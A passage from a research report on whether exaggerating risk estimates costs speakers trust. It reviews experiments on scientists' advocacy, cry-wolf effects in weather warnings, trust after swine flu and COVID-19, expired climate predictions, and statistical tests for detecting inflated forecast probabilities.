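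Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist who joins a protest with one who supports it from outside, both of whom have taken a side. Thürmer and colleagues compared an activist with a scientist who had shown no sign of activism, and they note that the oil-drilling experiment had no such scientist. Readers may penalize a scientist mostly for taking a side, and little more for acting on it. Thürmer's readers also saw both scientists, one after the other, which can make them notice a difference that readers of a single article would miss.

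Neither team's protester made a numerical claim. Thürmer's second scientist urged people to take drastic action to avoid the worst consequences of climate change. Some readers may have seen this as exaggeration, but the researchers didn't ask them.

### Dire messages and admitted doubts

In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer had 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read an article about global warming that ended either with terrible consequences or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical about global warming after reading the dire ending. In a second experiment, 45 people watched alarming videos about climate change, and those the researchers had first prompted to think of the world as fair ended up more sceptical.

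Feinberg and Willer propose that some people doubt a catastrophe that will hurt innocent people because it contradicts their belief in a fair world. Such readers would reject a true warning as readily as an inflated one. Both experiments measured belief in global warming, not trust in the speaker, and 45 people is a very small sample. In a much larger test in 63 countries, published by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues in 2024, text designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's sharing of climate information more than any other message did. Alarm may spread a message further while making some people doubt it.

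Whether a speaker should admit doubt bears more directly on exaggeration, since leaving out doubts is one way to exaggerate. In 2019, Lauren Howe and colleagues gave a national sample of Americans a prediction of how much global warming would raise the sea level. Some people saw only the most likely figure, while others also saw the worst case, or both the best and the worst case.

Giving both ends of the range made people trust the scientists more and accept the prediction more readily. Giving only the worst case did neither, though it didn't significantly lower trust. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a slanted estimate. The benefit of giving the full range disappeared when the scientists added that nobody could predict all the effects of the rising sea.

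Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues reported a clearer trade-off in 2021. In experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans, they compared vague reassurance about a COVID-19 vaccine with open descriptions of its good or bad features. Openness about the bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

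*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* reports two British experiments that compared persuasive messages with balanced ones, which gave risks, benefits and the quality of the evidence. People trusted the balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines as much as the persuasive one, and trusted the balanced message about nuclear power more. The balanced messages did best among people who started out neutral or opposed.

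Admitting uncertainty doesn't always help a speaker. Rabinovich and Morton, in *Unquestioned Answers or Unanswered Questions*, found that uncertainty about climate risks made a message more persuasive to people who think of science as a debate than to people who think of it as a search for absolute truth. According to the research review in the megastudy's plan, admitting uncertainty seems to raise trust on average, but some experiments have found the opposite.

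In Howe's and Petersen's experiments, as in the British ones, participants could tell from the message itself which speaker was more candid about the evidence. A speaker who says "20%" but believes 5% gives the audience no such clue.

### Why the costs differ

How much credibility a speaker loses depends mainly on how clearly they take a political side. Readers thought Dr Wilson's posts were more scientific than political, and five of the six versions did not reduce his credibility. Strongly partisan scientists lost between a quarter and three-fifths of their credibility with readers from the other party. Beall and colleagues found that readers' ideology made little difference to how they reacted to Wilson's proposals, and Dablander and colleagues found the same when a scientist joined a protest. Republicans in that experiment trusted the scientist least, but joining the protest didn't widen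 the gap. Readers' own politics seem to affect how much credibility a speaker loses mostly when the speaker names a party or candidate.

A speaker's credibility also depends on which policy they advocate. A general call for action in Kotcher's experiment and mild proposals in Beall's did not reduce credibility, but calls for nuclear power stations and compulsory flu shots did. Speakers can therefore lose credibility because listeners dislike the remedy, whatever they think of the evidence for the danger. Someone who warns of an epidemic and demands a vaccine mandate may find that people doubt the warning, and may wrongly conclude that the risk estimate was too high to be believed.

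Audience expectations could explain some of the remaining variation in results. Dutch readers of a question-and-answer site may expect friendly advice from a professor, while many Americans don't expect a scientist to be arrested or *Nature* to endorse a presidential candidate. Thürmer and colleagues cite surveys in which 54% of people worldwide supported scientists' advocacy and 20% opposed it. In the United States, 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans thought scientists should take an active part in public policy debates. People in the same audience will therefore disagree about whether a statement fits a scientist's role.

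This account is partly a guess made after seeing the results. Nobody has varied partisanship, expectations and the choice of policy in a single experiment, and the studies differ in their scales, countries and kinds of speaker.

### Testing an inflated number directly

The largest recent study of trust in climate scientists won't show how exaggerated forecasts affect that trust, because none of its 20 short interventions includes one. The organisers of this megastudy asked other researchers for ideas and chose the 20 to test against a control group in the United States. They registered their plan on 15 April 2026, before collecting any data. One text reports how accurate old climate models have proved, another explains peer review, and a third is an interview with Erik van Sebille, who ran the garden experiment. Participants rate climate scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and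 openness from 0 to 100, and can give money to the American Meteorological Society. The organisers plan to question some participants again a week later to see whether the effects last.

A direct test would need a speaker whose private estimate the experimenter knows. Two groups of readers could see the same warning, one with "5%" in it and the other with "20%", and some readers could then learn that the speaker had privately written down 5%. Comparing the two groups before that disclosure would show whether a higher number lowers trust when nobody can check it. The responses of readers who learned the private figure would show how much proven exaggeration lowers trust. In Thaler, Toma and Wang's experiment with boxes of coloured balls, some senders exaggerated a known probability, but the researchers measured how far receivers believed the messages, not what they came to think of the senders.

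A speaker who loses trust by exaggerating may also still gain influence. Suppose a listener who thinks a risk is 2% moves towards a speaker's figure in proportion to the speaker's credibility rating. Thürmer's readers gave the non-activist scientist 8.15 out of 10, so an honest "20%" from that scientist would move the listener to 16.7%. Now suppose exaggerating lowered the speaker's rating to 6.71, the rating of the activist who had been arrested. Any stated figure above about 24% would still move the listener further than the honest one, and "30%" would move them to 20.8%. Nobody has shown that people use trust in this way, but if they do, a penalty of this size would not stop a speaker who cares only about the next decision from exaggerating.

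A loss of credibility would matter more to a speaker who has to be believed again. Most experiments on how advocacy and alarm affect a speaker's credibility last a few minutes and end before anyone can learn whether the danger was real, so they can't measure how a false alarm affects whether people believe the next warning.

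## What happened to trust after real warnings

Officials and scientists have warned of many dangers that did not appear, and researchers have sometimes measured what the public thought of the people who gave the warnings. This evidence covers months or years of real storms, epidemics and climate predictions. It is weaker on exaggeration itself, because researchers mostly counted false alarms and failed predictions, or asked people whether they thought someone had exaggerated. Only one speaker in these cases, the American immunologist Anthony Fauci, admitted to adjusting a public number with the audience in mind.

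### Why most honest warnings fail

Suppose protecting a town from a flood costs $5 million, and a flood does $100 million of damage if nobody has prepared. If the chance of a flood is 10%, doing nothing costs $10 million on average, twice as much as protecting the town. The *cost-loss rule* is to act whenever the chance of a flood is higher than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent, which is 5% in this case.

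Suppose the river threatens the town on 100 occasions, with a 10% chance of a flood each time. An official who follows the rule warns every time. The town spends $500 million and avoids about ten floods that would have cost $1 billion, so the warnings were well worth it, but about 90 of the 100 were false alarms. An honest, perfectly calibrated official would have said "10%" each time, but one who believed 10% and said "40%" would have had the same 90 false alarms. People who remember only the warnings and the dry streets can't tell the two officials apart.

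The right threshold varies with the precaution. If sandbags prevented only half the damage, the town should wait for a 10% chance of flooding. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action*, a 2026 paper on health planning, applies the same reasoning to disease. Checking that a laboratory is ready costs little, so health officials can do it even if many of the alarms prove false, but they need more confidence before they reorganise hospitals.

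A false alarm can be the right decision even when it is very expensive. In 1976 the authorities in Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people from around the volcano La Soufrière, and no major eruption followed. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) reports that later assessments judged the evacuation justified, while failures to warn of other eruptions have drawn lasting criticism. One of those eruptions, at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985, caused mudflows that killed more than 20,000 people.

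The rule also gives honest officials a reason to exaggerate if they expect people to ignore an accurate estimate that sounds low. In one experiment, students played road managers who had to decide each night whether to salt the roads, which was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Those who saw the probability made better decisions overall than those who saw only a temperature forecast. But when the chance was between 17% and 23%, they salted less often than the others, apparently because a chance of about 20% seemed small.

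### False alarms in the laboratory

When people respond less to warnings after false alarms, psychologists call it the *cry-wolf effect*. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn tested it with the same road-salting game. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was 20% or more. A computer aid advised them over 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. The researchers varied how readily the aid advised salting, and therefore how often it was wrong.

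| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

(A compliance score of 1.00 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of students who got no advice.)

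Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but by less than half a point. Compliance was highest at the two middle settings. At the 40% setting, the aid had the fewest false alarms, but the students ignored it, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezes. False-alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment can't show how people react when nine in ten warnings are false.

Half of the students who got advice also saw the probability of freezing. Among those whose advice used the correct 20% threshold, seeing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though that difference could be due to chance. Raising the threshold to 30% to cut false alarms made no significant difference to compliance or trust. If an adviser says there is a 30% chance of freezing and the roads don't freeze, the listener has less reason to feel misled than if the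 adviser had only said "salt the roads".

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found something similar in a more abstract game. Students decided 100 times whether to pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. They saw either the probability of the loss, a bare recommendation, both, or neither. Bare recommendations were better at keeping people to the choice they would have made without a forecast, while probabilities were better at getting them to change it when they should. False alarms hurt the recommendations more than the probabilities, which Bolton and Katok attribute to the recommendations' false certainty. Giving people both captured most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the recommendation was worked out, without giving the probability, helped little.

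None of these experiments included an exaggerated probability. Trust in an inflated estimate should be more fragile than trust in an honest one, because if a speaker says "60%" when the true probability is 10%, the event will fail to happen far more often than the estimate implies. But a listener would need a fair number of warnings to notice.

Inaccurate forecasts can lower trust in later, more accurate ones. In the earlier salting experiment, students rated their trust in a set of fairly accurate forecasts at 2.86 out of 5 when they saw them first, and at 2.36 when they saw them after a run of inaccurate ones. Trust may also have declined as the task went on. Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, likewise found that farmers revised their view of a forecast's accuracy after false alarms.

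### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. The rate varies from place to place, so researchers can compare areas with high and low rates.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. They estimate that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. They inferred from the casualties that fewer people took shelter in these places, but did not observe this directly.

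They also found that longer warning times saved about as many lives as were lost because of false alarms. The National Weather Service therefore could not reduce casualties by issuing warnings more or less readily.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states and found that the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action. Respondents guessed that the rate was 39% on average, when the average for their counties was about 87%, and their guesses did not correlate with the true rates.

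People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 8% for every ten-point increase in their guess. In NPR Illinois' *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (2026), the researcher Trujillo-Falcón describes the same pattern and calls some fears about over-warning myths. But this doesn't show that false alarms encourage sheltering, because someone who goes down to the basement at every warning has more chances to notice that no tornado came.

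When Lim and colleagues asked people how false alarms affected them, 58% said they became more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess later warnings. The strongest feeling after a false alarm was relief. The percentages reflect people's predictions about their own behavior, so they are weaker evidence than what people did.

The findings of a third study fall between those of the first two. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a warning, while they could still remember what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, but they did not think false alarms were more common than people in other counties did.

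It is hard to see how people could react to a false-alarm rate they don't know, but they may remember a wasted evening in the basement or copy neighbours who have stopped reacting. The rate may also be a proxy for how remote a place is. Lim and colleagues note that a warning counts as false if officials cannot confirm that a tornado occurred, which is presumably more common where few people live. Such places may also be further from a hospital, in which case more people would die there even if everyone obeyed every warning.

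Lim and colleagues may also have missed a real effect. Nearly a third of their respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been a false alarm, so false-alarm rates did not vary much. The average county had only about 13 warnings, too few to measure its rate precisely. A moderate cry-wolf effect is still possible, but the evidence suggests that most people keep responding even when most warnings are false alarms.

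Repeated alarms with no danger behind them may be worse. Nautilus describes the town of Carnation, Washington, where faults and mistakes set off a dam-failure siren eight times in four years. During the first alarm, in July 2020, cars filled the roads out of town. During later alarms, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Her reasoning is sound, because a broken siren gives no information about the dam, while a false tornado warning is usually prompted by a real storm.

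### The 2009 swine flu

During epidemics, people have openly accused the authorities of exaggerating. A new strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in Mexico and the United States in spring 2009, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 June. Governments ordered millions of vaccine doses, many of which arrived after infections had peaked. The outbreak was much milder than people had feared.

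Critics said the WHO had overstated the threat in a way that benefited drug companies. In 2010 the *British Medical Journal* reported that some scientists who had advised the WHO on flu had been paid by firms that made flu drugs and vaccines. The WHO had also removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its website's description of pandemics shortly before it declared the pandemic. An independent review committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance.

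These facts do not amount to strategic exaggeration as this report defines it. The WHO's declaration concerned how far the virus had spread, and it had spread around the world. The WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, said the same day that she expected the pandemic to be moderate in severity, at least in its early days. The payments the advisers received gave them a possible motive, but do not show what they privately believed.

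Worst-case estimates probably added to the impression of exaggeration. In July 2009 England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, gave 65,000 swine flu deaths as a worst case for the United Kingdom. The country had 457. A worst case is supposed to be unlikely, so the low toll does not prove the estimate wrong, but many people probably took it as a forecast.

By chance, Swiss researchers had already begun a survey about trust in how institutions handle bird flu. Bangerter, Krings and colleagues (2012), in *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions Relative to the 2009 H1N1*, questioned 602 people in French-speaking Switzerland in spring 2009 and again a year later. Trust fell in seven of the eight institutions, most sharply in the WHO, the pharmaceutical industry and medical organisations, though medical organisations remained the most trusted.

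In 2010, 79% of respondents agreed that the media had exaggerated the risk, and 44% of those asked thought the Swiss government had overstated the crisis to use up its stocks of the flu drug Tamiflu. These questions measured suspicion directly, but only the second survey included them, so the answers can't be compared with opinions about bird flu a year earlier.

Bangerter and colleagues suggest that trust in the WHO and the drug companies fell together because of the conflict-of-interest allegations, which the media covered just before the second survey. That is plausible, but the survey had no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic or the news about it. Trust in the media and the food industry also fell. In 2010, the researchers asked half the respondents about swine flu and the other half about bird flu. Trust was about the same in both groups, so the loss was not confined to swine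 flu, which had caused the disappointment.

Some of the fall in trust may have been a return to normal. People who answered the first survey once the outbreak had begun started out slightly more trusting than the others and then lost slightly more trust. People often rally round authorities early in a crisis, so a survey that starts then will show a decline even if the authorities do nothing wrong.

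### COVID-19 and the herd-immunity number

The next pandemic, COVID-19, killed millions of people, but some still thought the media were exaggerating. For *Trust in Science, Perceived Media Exaggeration About COVID-19, and Social Distancing Behavior* (2021), Neureiter, Stubenvoll and colleagues surveyed 731 people in Austria during the first lockdown, in spring 2020, and 416 of them again a month later. Participants used a five-point scale to rate statements such as that the media portrayed the situation as worse than it was.

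People who perceived more exaggeration at the time of the first survey reported less distancing in the second, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier distancing. The effect was small. Each extra point of perceived exaggeration was associated with 0.13 points less distancing, while average distancing fell by about 0.8 points over the month as restrictions eased.

Low trust in science predicted a later belief that the media exaggerated, but that belief did not predict a later loss of trust in science. So people may have called the coverage exaggerated because they already distrusted the experts in it. A single survey that finds both distrust and suspicions of exaggeration cannot show which came first, but these results suggest that distrust often does. One month is a short time, though, and people could lose trust more slowly.

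Fauci's case is different because he described his own reasoning. He was the US government's best-known adviser on the pandemic, and during 2020 his public estimate of the herd-immunity threshold, the share of people who must be immune before a virus stops spreading, rose from 60–70% to as much as 85%. In December he explained the change to Donald McNeil of *The New York Times*. He had been saying 70% to 75% when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls showed 60% or more, he thought "I can nudge this up a bit" and went to 80% and 85%.

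Fauci also said that nobody knew the true number, and that he thought it was between 70% and 90% but was not going to say 90%. His answer of 70% to 75% was therefore at the bottom of that range. He seems to have understated the threshold to avoid discouraging people, then raised his public estimate towards what he believed as they became more willing to be vaccinated. McNeil reported that new scientific evidence was also part of the reason for the increase.

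This is a clear case of an expert choosing a number partly for its likely effect on the audience, and a listener who learned of it would have good reason to wonder about Fauci's other numbers. It is not strategic exaggeration of a risk, because the threshold is not a probability of harm and even his highest figure, 85%, was within his own range. Within days, Senator Marco Rubio accused him of lying. The effect on public trust is hard to isolate because Americans were already sharply divided over Fauci.

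### Climate predictions that expired

Rode and Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. According to the university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), the dates of 48 of them had passed uneventfully by the end of 2020. The biologist Paul Ehrlich described some of his forecasts of environmental collapse as near certain. The then Prince Charles repeatedly warned of irretrievable ecosystem collapse, setting a new date when the old one passed.

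All 48 forecasts failed, but the way they were collected allowed almost no other result. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, point out that apocalyptic forecasts can be observed only when they fail, since nobody would be left to record one that came true. A collection of apocalyptic forecasts also leaves out ordinary ones, such as how much the planet would warm by a given year, which could have come true and been recorded.

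That does not excuse the forecasters, because many of these predictions were of disasters that people would have survived and noticed. One failure is enough to discredit someone who was nearly certain, but the failures are much weaker evidence against someone who claimed only a small chance. If 48 independent disasters each had a 2% chance of happening, there would be a 38% chance that none of them happened. At 5% each, that chance would be about 9%.

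Some predictions, like Prince Charles's, were also conditional on people not acting. A warning that the world will soon pass a point of no return is even harder to score, because the date can pass without any obvious change even if the warning was right.

About 43% of the predictions did not mention uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their predictions, and non-scientists in less than half. Predictions without uncertainty had more search results online, so the public heard more from the less careful forecasters. Rode and Fischbeck conclude that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Even if every forecaster was sincere, the most widely seen predictions would have been overconfident.

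Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed forecasts undermine trust in the science, but they studied the forecasts, not how the public responded to them. The longest record of public opinion comes from Gallup, which has asked Americans since 1997 whether the news generally exaggerates the seriousness of global warming. The share who said it did was 31% in 1997, 41% in 2009 and 48% in 2010, then fell back to about a third later in the 2010s.

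The share of people answering "exaggerated" peaked just after hackers published climate scientists' emails, during an economic slump. If expired predictions were driving these answers, the share should have kept rising as more predicted dates passed. Republicans choose "exaggerated" much more often than Democrats, though both have lived through the same failed predictions. The question also asks about the news, so someone who trusts scientists but dislikes headlines could answer "exaggerated".

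Climate scientists' main projections have been much more accurate than the apocalyptic ones. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 model projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with observed temperatures. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did after adjusting for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. Most of the 48 expired predictions that some people use to judge climate science did not come from its models.

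### Scientists who may understate

In a 2013 paper, *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists had tended to underestimate rather than exaggerate the effects of climate change, such as rising sea levels. They blamed the scientific norms of restraint and scepticism, which make a dramatic claim feel less respectable than a cautious one. The reputation models similarly predict that advisers who fear looking alarmist will stay silent, but Brysse and colleagues were describing a professional habit, which can lower what scientists actually believe as well as what they report.

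Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls their examples "weak tea". He thinks they show that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe. For example, when modellers can't yet simulate the collapse of an ice sheet, they may leave it out, and the published number will be too low even though no one softened it. He also cites dramatic predictions by scientists, including predictions in the 2010s that Arctic sea ice would soon disappear and a 2008 paper's prediction of imminent global cooling.

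Another climate scientist, commenting under the article as Stefan, replied that such people are exceptions. He wrote that scientists who speak out risk ridicule and public attacks, and that reports many people must agree on drift towards the lowest common denominator. Schmidt is more convincing about the evidence, because we can't tell why an estimate was too low just from the fact that it was. But his dramatic examples show only that some scientists take the risk, not how many keep quiet.

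Schmidt also discusses a motive for understating risk that resembles Fauci's. If frightening people makes them give up, a scientist who wants action might play down the worst cases to keep them hopeful. He calls this a "reverse double ethical bind", after Schneider, and sees little evidence that scientists do it. Still, wanting action doesn't always give a speaker a reason to raise an estimate.

### Disasters that people prevented

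A warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it. If they stop an epidemic, repair faulty software or ban a chemical, the predicted harm never happens. Taking shelter does not affect whether a tornado comes, so forecasters can check a tornado warning.

Ozone is the best-documented case. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, larger than anyone had predicted, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of these gases. Most of the ozone layer is still there, but a later simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA found that two-thirds of it would have gone by 2065 without the agreement. Anyone who remembers only the warnings and the lack of a catastrophe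 might conclude that the chemists had exaggerated.

The millennium bug is harder to judge. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers warned that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong, even in countries such as Italy and South Korea, which had prepared much less. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries benefited from software that others had fixed, and some depended less on computers.

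Telling a prevented disaster from an exaggerated one requires an estimate of what would have happened without the warning. Scientists could make that estimate for ozone because they understood the chemistry. For the millennium bug, people could compare those who prepared with those who didn't. Vaccination can't explain much of swine flu's mild outcome, since many doses arrived late and few people took them.

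Research on trust has the same problem. To show that a failed warning reduced trust, researchers need to know how much trust people would have had without it, and the Swiss survey and the Gallup series have no such comparison. The salting experiment gives the firmest evidence of cause because the researchers assigned false-alarm rates at random, but it covers only students and small stakes. A better field study would question people before a warning and follow them afterwards, along with people in a similar region that never received one. The questions would cover competence and motives separately, as Bangerter and colleagues recommend.

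## Statistical tests for inflated probabilities, and their limits

A long run of false alarms can show that a speaker's probabilities are too high, although a single one can't. If events that someone gives a 20% chance happen only 5% of the time, the stated probabilities are inflated, whatever the cause. Statisticians and economists can measure this bias from a record of forecasts, and they can also look for insincerity before anyone knows the outcome. All these methods examine the speaker's numbers, not the audience's reaction. Most detect any kind of bias, and only a few test for strategic exaggeration.

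### Calibration curves and The Weather Channel

To draw a calibration curve, a tester groups forecasts by their stated probability, calculates how often the event happened in each group, and plots that frequency against the stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it represent probabilities that were too high.

In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 169,163 rain forecasts from the company's website with the records of nearby weather stations. The company's forecasts reach millions of Americans. Bickel and Kim collected the forecasts between November 2004 and January 2006, for 42 cities and up to nine days ahead.

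When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. To see whether luck could explain a gap like this, Bickel and Kim calculated the range in which a calibrated forecaster's results would fall 99% of the time:

f ± 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N)

Here f is the stated probability and N is the number of forecasts. The channel forecast a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, so the range is 18.5% to 21.5%. It should have rained on about 990 of those days, but it rained on only about 270.

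Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, but those at the low end were too high. This raised the average same-day forecast to 23.2%, although it rained only 18.0% of the time. In the warm months, the average was nearly nine points too high.

Bickel and Kim suspect that the software was responsible. The channel's forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than entering a probability. A program then made the smallest changes to the other weather figures needed to match the new description. It counted any chance of precipitation up to 29% as a dry forecast, and it seems to have treated all dry forecasts much the same.

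Human forecasters rarely adjusted the forecasts for more than six days ahead, which were worse than the shorter-range ones. Nine days ahead, the computer's forecast probabilities of rain ranged from 0% to 60%, but the actual frequency of rain ranged only from 12% to 32%. Some of the probabilities were far too high and others far too low, even though the program had no motive to exaggerate.

### How many forecasts a test needs

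The rarer an event, the more forecasts a tester needs to detect inflated probabilities. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, but people who warn of rare disasters may wait decades.

Suppose a speaker says 10% and a critic suspects that the true rate is 5%. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a calibrated speaker, and an 80% chance of catching one whose events really happen 5% of the time. The number of questions needed is approximately

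n = [(1.645 × √(s(1 − s)) + 0.842 × √(t(1 − t))) / (s − t)]²

where s is the stated probability, t is the true rate, and the two constants come from the normal distribution and match the 5% and 80% standards. With s = 0.10 and t = 0.05, the sum in the inner brackets is 0.494 + 0.183 = 0.677. Dividing by 0.05 gives 13.5, and squaring gives 183. If the speaker is calibrated, about 18 of the 183 events should happen. The tester would conclude that the probabilities were too high if 11 or fewer did.

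| Stated probability | True rate | Questions needed | Events expected if the stated probability is right | Events expected at the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | about 30 | 6 | 2 |
| 10% | 5% | about 180 | 18 | 9 |
| 2% | 1% | about 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 2,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 20,000 | 20 | 10 |

To detect forecasts that double the true probabilities, a tester needs enough of them to imply about 20 events. Someone who published one 1% forecast a month would need more than 160 years to make that many.

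Real speakers also give different probabilities to different events. A tester can add up the stated probabilities to get the expected number of events, then compare it with the number that happened. The standard deviation is √(Σp(1 − p)). For example, 20 forecasts of 10% and 20 of 30% imply eight events, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. If only two happen, the shortfall is about 2.4 standard deviations, which a calibrated forecaster would see about one time in a hundred.

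These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Fifty questions about the same epidemic are not, because most of the answers depend on how severe the virus turns out to be. If it turns out to be mild, a forecaster who overestimated its severity would seem to have exaggerated on most of them because of that one error.

An extinction forecast can't be usefully scored, because it can only be scored if people survive. If the forecast probability of extinction is p, the Brier score is then p², which is lowest, and therefore best, for a forecaster who says 0%. A proper scoring rule is no longer proper when one of the two outcomes can't be scored, so every forecaster has a reason to state a lower probability than they believe. A tester could instead score the same person's forecasts of smaller accidents in the same field, but that person might report those probabilities accurately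 and exaggerate only the figure that makes headlines.

### Measuring exaggeration against a consensus

Economists have used stock analysts to measure exaggeration because analysts forecast the same companies' profits every quarter and the actual figures soon come out. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) sets out the principle behind the method, which is that an honest forecast is uncorrelated with its own error. If an analyst's boldest forecasts regularly overshoot, either a reader or the analyst could improve them by making them less extreme.

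Eric Zitzewitz found in his doctoral thesis, *Essays in organizational economics* (2001), that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by a factor of about 2.4. If the consensus forecast is a profit of $1.00 a share and an analyst who exaggerates by that factor forecasts $1.24, the best estimate is $1.10.

Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, give a formula for a similar measure. An analyst combines the consensus c with private information to reach a forecast f, and the profit turns out to be z. The tester fits the line

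f − z = a + b(f − c)

to many forecasts. If the analyst gives private information the weight that would minimise errors, b is zero. Otherwise b = 1 − h/k, where h is the best weight and k is the weight the analyst actually used. The exaggeration factor k/h is therefore 1/(1 − b), and a factor of 2.4 corresponds to a slope of 0.58.

The same calculation works for yes-or-no events. Suppose most specialists give each of many dangers a 5% chance, one speaker gives each a 15% chance, and 9% of them happen. The speaker was right to be above the consensus, but went ten percentage points above it when four were justified, so the exaggeration factor is 10/4, or 2.5.

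Chen and Jiang applied their formula to 1.37 million forecasts by 5,306 analysts between 1985 and 2001. The average slope was 0.19, which implies only about 1.2 times the justified weight, though they used a different database from Zitzewitz. The slope was 0.75 when analysts were above the consensus, which implies about four times the justified weight. It was −0.14 when they were below the consensus, so they departed from it slightly less than they should have.

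Chen and Jiang found the same pattern with a cruder test. They counted how often analysts' forecasts above the consensus proved too high and how often those below it proved too low, each of which should happen half the time. Forecasts above the consensus were too high in 67% of cases, but those below it were too low in only 41%, so both kinds tended to be too high. If analysts had merely been overconfident in their own information, their forecasts would have tended to be too high when above the consensus and too low when below it.

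The effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasts in this very large record, because surprises in one industry affect many companies at once. Chen and Jiang therefore grouped the forecasts by industry and quarter when they calculated their margins of error, which left roughly 4,500 groups.

People can exaggerate how much they differ from others without wanting to raise the estimate. Ottaviani and Sørensen model a contest in which forecasters who are right share a prize. Forecasters have an incentive to move further from the consensus, because those who stay near it would share the prize with many others. Someone who hopes to be remembered as the only person who predicted a disaster has a similar incentive.

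Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, tested for exaggeration in 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* published from 1972 to 2004. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the best weight of 0.13, and so exaggerated their disagreements with one another. Yet as a group they underestimated growth, forecasting 2.7% on average when actual growth was 3.2%.

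### Working out which mistake a forecaster fears

Some forecasters would rather overestimate than underestimate, or the reverse. A budget official may prefer to predict too large a deficit, because a deficit larger than forecast is more embarrassing than a smaller one. *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002) infers from a forecaster's errors the preference that would make those errors sensible.

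In the simplest version, the forecaster loses 1 for each point by which the forecast is too high and w for each point by which it is too low. The outcome will then exceed the best forecast with probability 1/(1 + w). If both errors are equally bad, w is 1 and the outcome should exceed the forecast half the time.

Elliott and colleagues applied this to the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries. For Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the deficit was smaller than the current-year forecast in 15 or 17 of 20 years. If the deficit exceeds the forecast in five of 20 years, then 1/(1 + w) = 0.25 and w is 3. With three of 20 years, w is nearly 6. The IMF's forecasters behaved as if underestimating a deficit were three to six times as bad as overestimating it.

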